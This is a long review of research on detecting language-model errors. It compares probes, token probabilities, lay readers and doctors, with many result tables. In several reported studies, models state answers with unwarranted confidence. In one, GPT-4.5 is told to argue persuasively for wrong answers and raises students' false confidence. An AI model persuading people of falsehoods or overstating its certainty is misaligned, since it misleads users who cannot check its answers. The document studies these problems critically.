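| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

On trivia the probe was no better than token probability, which takes almost no extra computation and needs no training. Its biggest advantage was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular falsehoods. This is encouraging, because a model is likely to repeat a popular falsehood in every sample. But the comparison favors the probe, because it was trained on labeled answers and the other two signals need no labels.

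Some probes can be used before the model answers. The coding probe, for example, used activations from the end of the prompt. Such a score is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so, like the score that Xia and colleagues simulated, it can only measure how hard the task is for the model.

Early probes also seem to work less well for models that reason at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict the success of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting. A linear probe, which uses a weighted sum as above, had an AUROC of 0.64. A small neural network got 0.76 from the same kind of activations, so they contained some information that a weighted sum couldn't extract.

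### Predicting whether a model will catch its own error

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity predicts if it will detect and correct its own mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions without any reasoning and stated its confidence. In a new prompt, it was shown its answer and asked whether it was correct, Y or N. It then gave a second answer.

Gemma was lenient when judging its own answers, accepting 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. It therefore flagged 32% of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and 2% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate).

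The probe used activations at the line break right after the answer, where the model had processed the question and answer but not yet the request to check them. Kumaran and colleagues trained separate probes for separate targets:

| AUROC for predicting | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma accepts its answer | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The same, among wrong answers only | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
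| Whether the second answer is right, when Gemma changes a wrong one | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

So the verdict was almost fully determined before the model was asked for it, and neither signal from the model's output predicted it nearly as well. The model also appears to use this information. When the researchers scrambled the answer's tokens, Gemma almost completely lost its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability.

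Predicting which corrections would succeed was much harder. About a third of the wrong answers that Gemma changed became right, and the probe was only modestly better than chance at identifying them. It did better (0.81 to 0.86) when the wrong answers came from another model. Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly itself, so it often had the right answer available.

None of these figures measures how well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.99 for predicting the verdict does not mean near-perfect error detection, because the verdict itself missed 68% of errors. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favored Y over N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

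### Truth or the model's own verdict?

This raises a problem for probes trained on correctness. A model's judgment of its own answers is usually right, so a probe could learn to predict that judgment, score well on most tests, and still miss every error that the model would judge correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this on cases where the model misjudged its answer.

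Suppose a model is asked for 14 × 14 and either answers 197 and labels it correct, or answers 196, the right answer, and labels it incorrect. A probe that measures truth should score the 196 higher, while a probe that measures the model's verdict should score the 197 higher.

Lu sampled eight answers per question from four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using math problems and questions about film actors. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu kept one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu then dropped the pairs where the model was unsure about either answer.

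These probes are simpler than logistic regression. Each one is a difference between average activations, and an answer's score is how far its activations point in that direction. Write RA for the average activations of right answers that the model accepts, RR for right answers it rejects, WA for wrong answers it accepts and WR for wrong answers it rejects. Then

verdict direction = ½ [(RA − RR) + (WA − WR)]

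truth direction = ½ [(RA − WA) + (RR − WR)]

The two add up to RA − WR. If a training set contains mostly right answers that the model accepts and wrong answers that it rejects, a probe will learn roughly this sum, and the data won't show which part the probe uses to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Lu first trained an ordinary probe on correctness alone, subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers. Lu used one subject for training and tested the probe on conflict cases from the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probe tended to rank accepted errors above rejected right answers. Its AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong answers in these cases was between 0.13 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

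The truth direction still predicted truth poorly after being separated from the verdict direction. When tested on the other subject, the verdict direction predicted verdicts with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93, while the truth direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, which is below chance. Even within the same subject, the truth direction beat chance in only one of eight cases. The pattern remained after adjusting for the length and probability of the answers.

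Lu selected the conflict cases on purpose, and the study doesn't estimate how common they are among ordinary answers. A probe that follows the model's verdict can still have a decent AUROC overall, because the verdict is usually right. But the errors that the model accepts most need a flag, since a user could find the rejected ones just by asking the model. Accepted errors made up two thirds of all Gemma's errors.

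Zhou and colleagues' results, however, suggest that probes do more than reproduce the model's verdict, since they beat P(True) by 0.74 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Activations may give a more finely graded version of the verdict than the model's reply does, as Kumaran and colleagues found for stated confidence. Training on labeled answers may also have taught the probes patterns specific to those questions. Lu tested only differences of averages, so a neural network or a probe tuned to one task might do better on the conflict cases. For now, a high AUROC on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a probe will catch wrong answers that the model still rates as correct.

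### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test that challenges both probes and sampling. They paired real scientists whose Wikipedia profiles are similar and, for each pair, wrote a description that fits both, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lectures, became a foreign member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choice is between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

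Many errors on the 2,925 questions do not come from missing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, got 24% of them wrong. In 61% of those cases, it answered correctly when asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist (for example, whether Einstein received the prize). Hu and colleagues think a strong association, such as between a scientist and an award, overrides the deciding fact.

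They tested error detection on a single small open model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Signal | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, where Llama knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Probe on changes between layers | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT (consistency of samples) | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Structural entropy of samples | 0.55 | 0.56 |
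| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Fact-checker with both profiles | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The two best probes beat every sampling method, but across all questions they still ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. Semantic entropy was barely better than guessing, although it averaged an AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues explain that the model often gives wrong answers with high confidence, so its samples rarely disagree.

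The fact-checker had a large advantage over the other signals because it could look up both scientists' full profiles after Llama had answered, so the comparison isn't fair. But its results do show that these errors are easy to find for anyone with a good source, such as an encyclopedia.

### New subjects and misleading context

A probe is only useful if it works on questions unlike those in its training set, and results on such questions are mixed. Even in Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, probe accuracy at the weaker model's best layer was 81% on cities and companies but only about 61% on animals and chemical elements.

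*No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, again using activations from before the answer. The probes generalized to several other question sets better than the comparison methods did, but failed on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. None of the other methods predicted success well on GSM8K either, so the task itself may be part of the reason.

Transfer between tasks can also work in only one direction. Kumaran and colleagues trained a second probe on a task where Gemma classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. That probe predicted Gemma's verdicts on its trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.93. The trivia probe reached only 0.59 on the sentence task, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on that task. Testing the trivia probe only on trivia would not have revealed this failure.

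*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of the same true and false statements. It argues that models' internal representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text. If so, a probe could fail on a new phrasing as well as on a new subject. The safest course is to label some answers from the setting where the probe will be used and measure its AUROC on those.

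Misleading text in the prompt is another risk, because many chatbots now answer from documents that they or their users supply. Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B that someone called Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, then asked it who the president of the United States was. The model gave the false name, and the tokens in that answer had higher raw scores than those in the answer it gave without the claim.

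They found the same pattern in a larger set of 3,000 questions whose supporting passages they had rewritten to mislead. The models now gave wrong answers to many questions they had mostly answered correctly before, yet a measure of uncertainty based on token scores fell.

Zhou and colleagues compared probes with other signals on questions without added passages, so their results don't show whether a probe would detect an error that came from a false claim in the prompt. Lu's results give some reason to doubt that it would. A model that bases its answer on such a claim will presumably also label the answer correct, and a probe that tracks that label would miss the error.

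### Who can use a probe

Once trained, a probe takes very little compute to run. The model has already computed the activations, so a linear probe only has to multiply and add a few thousand numbers. It needs no extra samples, which makes it attractive for long answers and slow reasoning models.

Using a probe requires access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because activations can't be computed without them. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those of their leading models private. Outside users of these private models see only the text and sometimes the token probabilities, so they can't train or run probes on them. The companies themselves could use probes to score whole answers, mark invented names within long ones, or decide which questions should go to a person.

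The same obstacle limits the probe evidence above to open models, most of them with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Probes could work better or worse in the much larger models that most people use.

An outsider could get around this problem by running an open model over a closed model's answer and probing the open model's activations. Probes work on text that the model didn't write, as Azaria and Mitchell's results on such statements show. But this amounts to checking the answer with a second model. Gorbett and colleagues used probes this way to classify claims with different models, and found that even models from different families often classify the same false claims as true.

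## Do ordinary readers spot wrong answers as well as the model's own confidence does?

A model's own confidence separates right answers from wrong ones clearly better than ordinary readers do, at least when the readers can't look anything up. The main evidence is the study by Steyvers and colleagues, which scored both on the same questions. It used models that are now old, and the newer experiments described below measured only readers' judgments.

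### Two judges, one set of answers

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a paid research platform. Each participant judged 40 answers. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. In the second, the other 179 saw explanations that the researchers had varied.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered four-option exam questions, from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions, although the version named in the paper is the smaller GPT-4o mini. For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability of the letter it chose, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four options added up to 1. For trivia, it was P(True), the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. Participants never saw these numbers.

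The explanations came from a second prompt, which gave the model its own answer and asked it to explain why it chose it. One question asked what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity and explained that objects that stick together move together. Participants read the question and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The same prompt was used for wrong answers, so those also had an argument in their favor.

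These are the results with the default explanations:

| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| Discrimination gap | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| Calibration error (ECE), model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error (ECE), readers | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
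| Calibration gap | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, readers rated the wrong one higher about 40% of the time, while the models' confidence was higher for the wrong one about 25% of the time. These rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.59 for readers and 0.75 for the models' confidence. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and each method wrongly flags a quarter of the right answers, the models' confidence would catch about 61% of the errors and readers about 36%. Flagging a quarter of all answers at random would catch 25%.

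People who thought they knew a subject were hardly better at spotting wrong answers. Participants estimated how they would score on each exam topic. For GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to get more than half right had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and there was no good evidence that the difference was real.

The calibration gap on the exam questions came mostly from readers trusting the models too much. Many rated the models' answers as very likely to be correct, though GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM 2 only 50%. The models' own confidence was also too high, but by less.

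On trivia the calibration gap almost disappeared, though the discrimination gap was the largest of the three. The small calibration gap is misleading because ECE doesn't distinguish between confidence that is too high and confidence that is too low. GPT-4o's confidence was generally too low and readers' was often too high, so their ECEs were similar. Readers were much worse than the model's own signal at picking out GPT-4o's errors, which a designer who looked only at calibration might miss.

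Steyvers and colleagues offer two untested guesses about why a model with a usable confidence signal would write explanations that don't show it. Companies train chatbots on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so this training may reward text that sounds more convincing than it should. Alternatively, a model that has already committed to an answer may continue with the text most likely to follow it, which is usually an assertive defense. The second guess fits the experiment especially well, because the prompt fixed the answer before the explanation began. A model that reasons first and answers afterward might express more doubt.

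### Longer explanations, more trust

In the second experiment, each answer came with one of nine kinds of explanation, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

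Readers responded strongly to the wording, trusting "sure" more than "somewhat sure" and "somewhat sure" more than "not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. But the extra text didn't help them find errors, as their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality.

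Both figures are lower than the first experiment's figure of about 0.59, probably because the researchers spread the three wordings evenly over the questions. Wrong answers were as likely as right ones to begin with "I am sure", so the wording often misled readers who paid attention to it.

A much smaller experiment suggests that length might affect detection after all. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 working adults to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, seven of which contained a planted error. Participants said only whether each answer was correct, so each length gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. The last column turns these into an area with the single-point formula:

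| Length of answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% | 0.48 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 0.68 |
| Long | 31% | 21% | 0.55 |

The seven errors are divided among three answer lengths, with only two or three at each length, so the apparent advantage of medium answers could come from whatever made those particular errors easy or hard to see. Steyvers and colleagues ran a much better test by varying the length of explanations for the same question, and they found no benefit from longer text.

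The errors that Friedman and colleagues planted are more informative because readers needed no outside knowledge to catch them. The researchers left GPT-5's reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so an answer could argue correctly that an assumption was unnecessary and then end by calling it necessary. Readers only had to notice that the last line contradicted the lines above it. Some did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But with both short and long answers, participants missed more than two thirds of the errors, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation for readers' poor scores.

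### Matching the words to the model's confidence

If readers respond to "I am not sure", a model could use those words when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues used a simple rule to estimate how much this would help. For GPT-3.5, the rule assigned "not sure" to answers with a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" to those between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" to anything higher. They then kept only the judgments from the second experiment where the participant happened to have seen the wording that the rule would have chosen. This must have left roughly a third of the judgments, because each question appeared about equally often with each wording.

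| AUROC | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.689 | 0.781 |

Readers' calibration error also fell, from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM 2, and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o. Matching narrowed the discrimination gap by about one third to two thirds.

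These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the two cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's answers had an AUROC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, a little over half of the improvement in each measure. However, the effect doesn't depend on one way of writing the explanations. Another 81 people read default explanations that the model had rewritten to sound either more or less sure, and after the same selection their AUROCs were 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

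No participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Someone who did might learn to take "not sure" seriously, or might stop noticing it. Selecting judgments from a mixed set can't show which would happen.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also damage a good answer. GPT-3.5's original answer to the cart question was right. When the prompt asked for a short explanation of why it was not sure, the model raised a false doubt, that the carts might have different velocities, and then named momentum as the correct option. A plain statement of low confidence would avoid this problem.

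Even perfect wording would only convey the model's own confidence. On the exam questions, participants chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Wording matched to the model's confidence helped them recognize doubtful answers, but they still had no better answers to replace them with.

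### How far the comparison carries

The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers. Earlier research found that people without specialist training get about 35% of such exam questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants judging trivia were told not to look anything up. Readers therefore had to judge from the text alone. This is similar to skimming a chatbot's reply on an unfamiliar subject, but it doesn't represent readers who know the subject or look up the answer.

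The choice of questions seems to have done little to inflate the models' advantage over readers. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the range of model confidence evenly, which could have raised the models' AUROC. But GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.78 on the full set of 14,042 exam questions and 0.751 on the selected ones, and GPT-4o's was 0.85 on 5,000 trivia questions and 0.781 on the selected ones. Only PaLM 2 did slightly better on the selected questions (0.746 against 0.73). Nobody tested readers on the full sets, where they might also have done better, so the size of the gap on ordinary questions is unknown.

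The selection of questions strongly affects how well calibrated readers appear. GPT-4o answered 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions correctly but 63% of the selected ones. A reader who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right would overestimate the model's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the selected questions and underestimate it by 5 points on the full set. The finding that readers overestimate models therefore depends partly on how many hard questions they see. With current models and everyday questions, readers could overestimate accuracy by less or even underestimate it.

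The models in this study are older, but their AUROCs were slightly higher than the average of about 0.71 that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives in its review of published figures. Some newer models do better, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.84 on questions about satellite images, but others don't. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another recent Google model, scored 0.367, the worst result in their study.

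*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that asking models directly for their confidence worked poorly on long reasoning tasks. If readers still score near 0.59 on hard tasks, a weak confidence signal might do no better than they do.

The model's confidence is the better judge in this comparison, but readers are easy to beat. The same review includes a simulation of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate among its remaining answers down to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, and few people would want a chatbot that did that.

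### Readers and newer models

The experiments so far can't show precisely whether newer models' errors are easier or harder to see, because the researchers arranged the errors themselves. In Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 people in the United States rated answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions. For each question, the researchers had a model write a correct answer and then a false one, so the same question could appear with either.

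On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the right answers about 0.8 points more accurate than the wrong ones. The difference was smaller (0.72) among people whose questionnaire responses showed a strong need for definite answers, and larger (0.93) among those who tolerate uncertainty well. So readers could tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree. But an AUROC can't be calculated from the difference in averages alone, because it also depends on how much individual ratings vary. The model was also asked to write the false answers, which may be easier or harder to spot than a model's natural mistakes, and the study therefore has no obvious equivalent of the model's confidence in a natural mistake.

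Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made the test harder by letting the model try to persuade people. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and got 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. After each conversation, the students gave a final answer and learned whether it was right.

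In the first conversation, students who disagreed with GPT-4.5 ended up accepting its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If we count each refusal to accept the answer as a flag, they flagged 39% of the wrong answers and 19% of the right ones, which gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.60. That is very close to what Steyvers and colleagues found, but there were so few first conversations that the difference between right and wrong answers could be due to chance.

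The fifth conversation was always about a question the student had been unsure of, and GPT-4.5 always took the opposite side. Students accepted its answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false, so they did no better than chance at telling the two apart. After the conversation, their average confidence on these questions rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

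In this last round, GPT-4.5 was trying to mislead people half the time, which ordinary chatbots don't do, so the experiment is better evidence of how convincing a false answer can be than of how often readers miss unintentional mistakes. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage only when people already felt very confident in their own position. Static hints, which stated an answer without arguing for it, showed no such advantage.

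Experience with a model helps readers judge its answers only if they learn the right ones. When participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on an assistant that was always right much more than on one that was always wrong (67% against 21% of the time). Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Chatbot users mostly lack such feedback, because they tend to ask about things they don't know and may never find out whether the reply was true.

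Trust in chatbots appears mainly to make people more lenient judges of answers, rather than better or worse ones. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people looked for answers with the help of a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. This means that people with more trust raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer wrong answers. People more familiar with chatbots also did worse when the answer was wrong, so practice alone had apparently not taught them to spot errors.

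### What checking adds

Outside the laboratory, readers can search the web. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and most said they check chatbot answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting the sources.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, measured how much this helps. They divided 560 people into three groups. One saw only questions and answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and the third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results. Everyone rated nine answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1: three right ones, three with a minor falsehood and three with a major one. As in the group's later experiment, the models had written the false answers on request. These are the average ratings,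 where 5 means completely accurate:

| | Right answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Supplied results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, readers rated right answers only 0.32 points higher than answers with a minor falsehood. Giving readers search results increased the difference to 0.62, and having them search increased it to 0.74. For major falsehoods, the difference was 0.97 without results, 1.34 with supplied results and 1.53 when readers searched.

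Search results supplied by the system and people's own searches lowered the ratings of false answers about equally, but only people's own searches raised the ratings of right answers. The results were equally relevant and accurate in both groups, so their quality doesn't explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people distrust a system when it supplies evidence for its own answer but readily believe it when the evidence contradicts that answer. If so, supplying sources would reduce over-reliance but do little to reduce under-reliance. People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their ratings of right answers (4.32 out of 5) than people without search results (3.91).

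Readers still failed to flag many errors after checking the search results. About 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer, so most readers had a correct answer available. Yet they rated minor falsehoods about 3.4 on average, which is on the "accurate" side of the scale. A false detail is easy to miss when the rest of the answer agrees with the search results, and readers may have decided that a mostly correct answer deserved a fairly high rating.

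The third group also searched because the experiment required it. People at home may skip the search when an answer already looks right, and Steyvers and colleagues found that a longer explanation was enough to raise readers' confidence. Readers could use the model's confidence to choose which answers to look up, since it requires no effort from them and is better than a first impression at ranking which answers are likely to be wrong.

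Search doesn't give people a lasting advantage over machines, because a program can search too, as the fact-checker did on the questions about pairs of similar scientists. No study has yet compared ordinary readers with an automated checker on a current model's naturally occurring mistakes while giving both the same sources.

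## Do domain experts spot wrong answers better than automated signals?

An expert can check an answer against knowledge that a lay reader lacks and the model may lack too. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors seem to catch more errors than the lay readers in the experiments above. But they still accept many wrong answers, and there is no good evidence that they spot errors better than a strong model's token probabilities do. None of the studies below scored doctors and a confidence signal on the same answers, so any comparison has to draw on separate experiments.

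### Confidence signals on medical exams

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, without showing any working. The researchers compared that stated confidence with the probability the model gave to the letter:

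| AUROC | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Token probability outperformed stated confidence for all nine models, and both signals tended to work better in more accurate models. Typical stated confidence was 90 or higher for every model.

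GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. At the best threshold, its token probability flagged 87% of its wrong answers and 21% of its right ones. That threshold rounds to 100%, so even a probability slightly below 100% counted as a flag. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the threshold using the same questions they tested it on, so it would probably perform slightly worse on a new exam.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) had twelve models express their confidence by dividing 100% among the four options of each question. GPT-4o gave its chosen answers an average of 64% when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

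Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models that reason at length usually settle on a letter before writing it, so the letter's probability may be a worse guide to whether the answer is right. Language also affects how well token probabilities work. On questions from mainland China's medical exam, the token probabilities of the two smallest models that Bentegeac and colleagues singled out had AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.59.

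### Doctors and models checking clinical notes

The closest thing to a direct comparison between doctors and models concerns errors in clinical notes rather than in a model's answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 925 notes. Clinically trained annotators had inserted one error into each of 475 notes and left the other 450 without errors. In one altered note, the diagnosis was aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, based on a sign that should have led to a diagnosis of thickened heart muscle.

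The models had to say whether each note contained an error, and their prompts included ten similar notes as examples. Two practicing doctors had done the same task in an earlier study, on 569 of the notes. These are the shares of each kind of error that they and two of the strongest models flagged:

| Kind of error | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 72% | 67% | 95% |
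| Management | 83% | 69% | 61% | 95% |
| Treatment | 72% | 73% | 83% | 95% |
| Drug therapy | 80% | 82% | 72% | 96% |
| Organism causing the illness | 73% | 43% | 67% | 89% |
| All errors (hit rate) | 81% | 71% | 67% | 95% |
| Clean notes flagged (false-alarm rate) | about 22% | about 28% | 21% | 48% |

Some figures in the last two rows are calculated. The overall hit rates weight each kind of error by how often it occurs in the full set. The false-alarm rates for GPT-5 and the doctors follow from their reported accuracy, assuming about half the notes the doctors read contained errors, as in the full set.

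GPT-4.1 was weakest on management errors, which concern the next step in a patient's care. Ahmed and colleagues explain that spotting these errors often requires connecting several sentences, such as a plan and an earlier series of lab results. Among the common kinds of error, Doctor 1 missed treatment errors most often, and Doctor 2 missed management errors most often. The organism row covers only 18 notes for the models and fewer for the doctors, so Doctor 2's 43% is weak evidence.

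GPT-5 flagged a far larger share of the errors than either doctor, but it also flagged nearly half of the clean notes. The single-point area, which accounts for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, is 0.80 for Doctor 1, 0.72 for Doctor 2 and 0.73 for each of the models. The fairest comparison is between Doctor 1 and GPT-4.1, because their false-alarm rates are almost equal. Doctor 1 caught 81% of the errors and GPT-4.1 caught 67%.

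However, GPT-5 also had to identify the wrong sentence, and it did so for 85% of the management errors, compared with 60% and 63% for the doctors, so it was not just flagging notes at random. If it had given each note a confidence score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, a stricter threshold might have kept most of those correct detections and removed many false alarms.

Two doctors are too few to represent a profession. They also agreed on only 69% of the 242 notes they both read, so another pair could have produced quite different figures.

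Automated checkers also do poorly on errors selected for being convincing. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, had a model invent false answers to medical research questions and called an answer "hard" if it fooled all three small models that screened it. On the hard answers, the best detector's F1 score, which combines hit rate and precision, was only 0.625. Giving the detectors the relevant medical knowledge improved their scores, so part of an expert's advantage may be information that a system could look up.

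### How often doctors catch a model's mistakes

Doctors can miss most of a model's errors when they review its writing as part of their ordinary work. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 replies to patients that an AI system had drafted, four of which contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The medical reference service epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

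Radiologists did much better on a task closer to their own specialty. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with or without help from GPT-4. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place. If a radiologist who gives a different diagnosis has in effect flagged GPT-4's, the rates were:

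| What the radiologist saw | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 20–37% | 12–25% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. For the list, rejecting a diagnosis means not choosing the first one.

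Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors. It did produce the highest diagnostic accuracy, 12 percentage points above working without GPT-4, but the improvement seems to have come from radiologists rejecting fewer right diagnoses and from GPT-4 being right in 16 cases instead of 15.

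The result for the list of five diagnoses is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. The evidence is thin, though, because GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases with the list, five with the answer alone and four with the reasoning. These were not all the same cases, so some of the difference may arise because some errors were easier to spot.

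### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Experts might do better if they could check a model's sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 exam questions, then saw the answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, along with passages the system had retrieved from guidelines and a textbook. The doctors rated whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own.

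Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which hides opposite effects. The published counts make it possible to split the 736 decisions by whether the system was right:

| | Decisions | Doctors right before | Doctors right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| System wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

The advice did harm when it was wrong, but it was right seven times out of eight. In 48 of the 92 decisions with wrong advice, the doctor had started with the right answer. Doctors kept that answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

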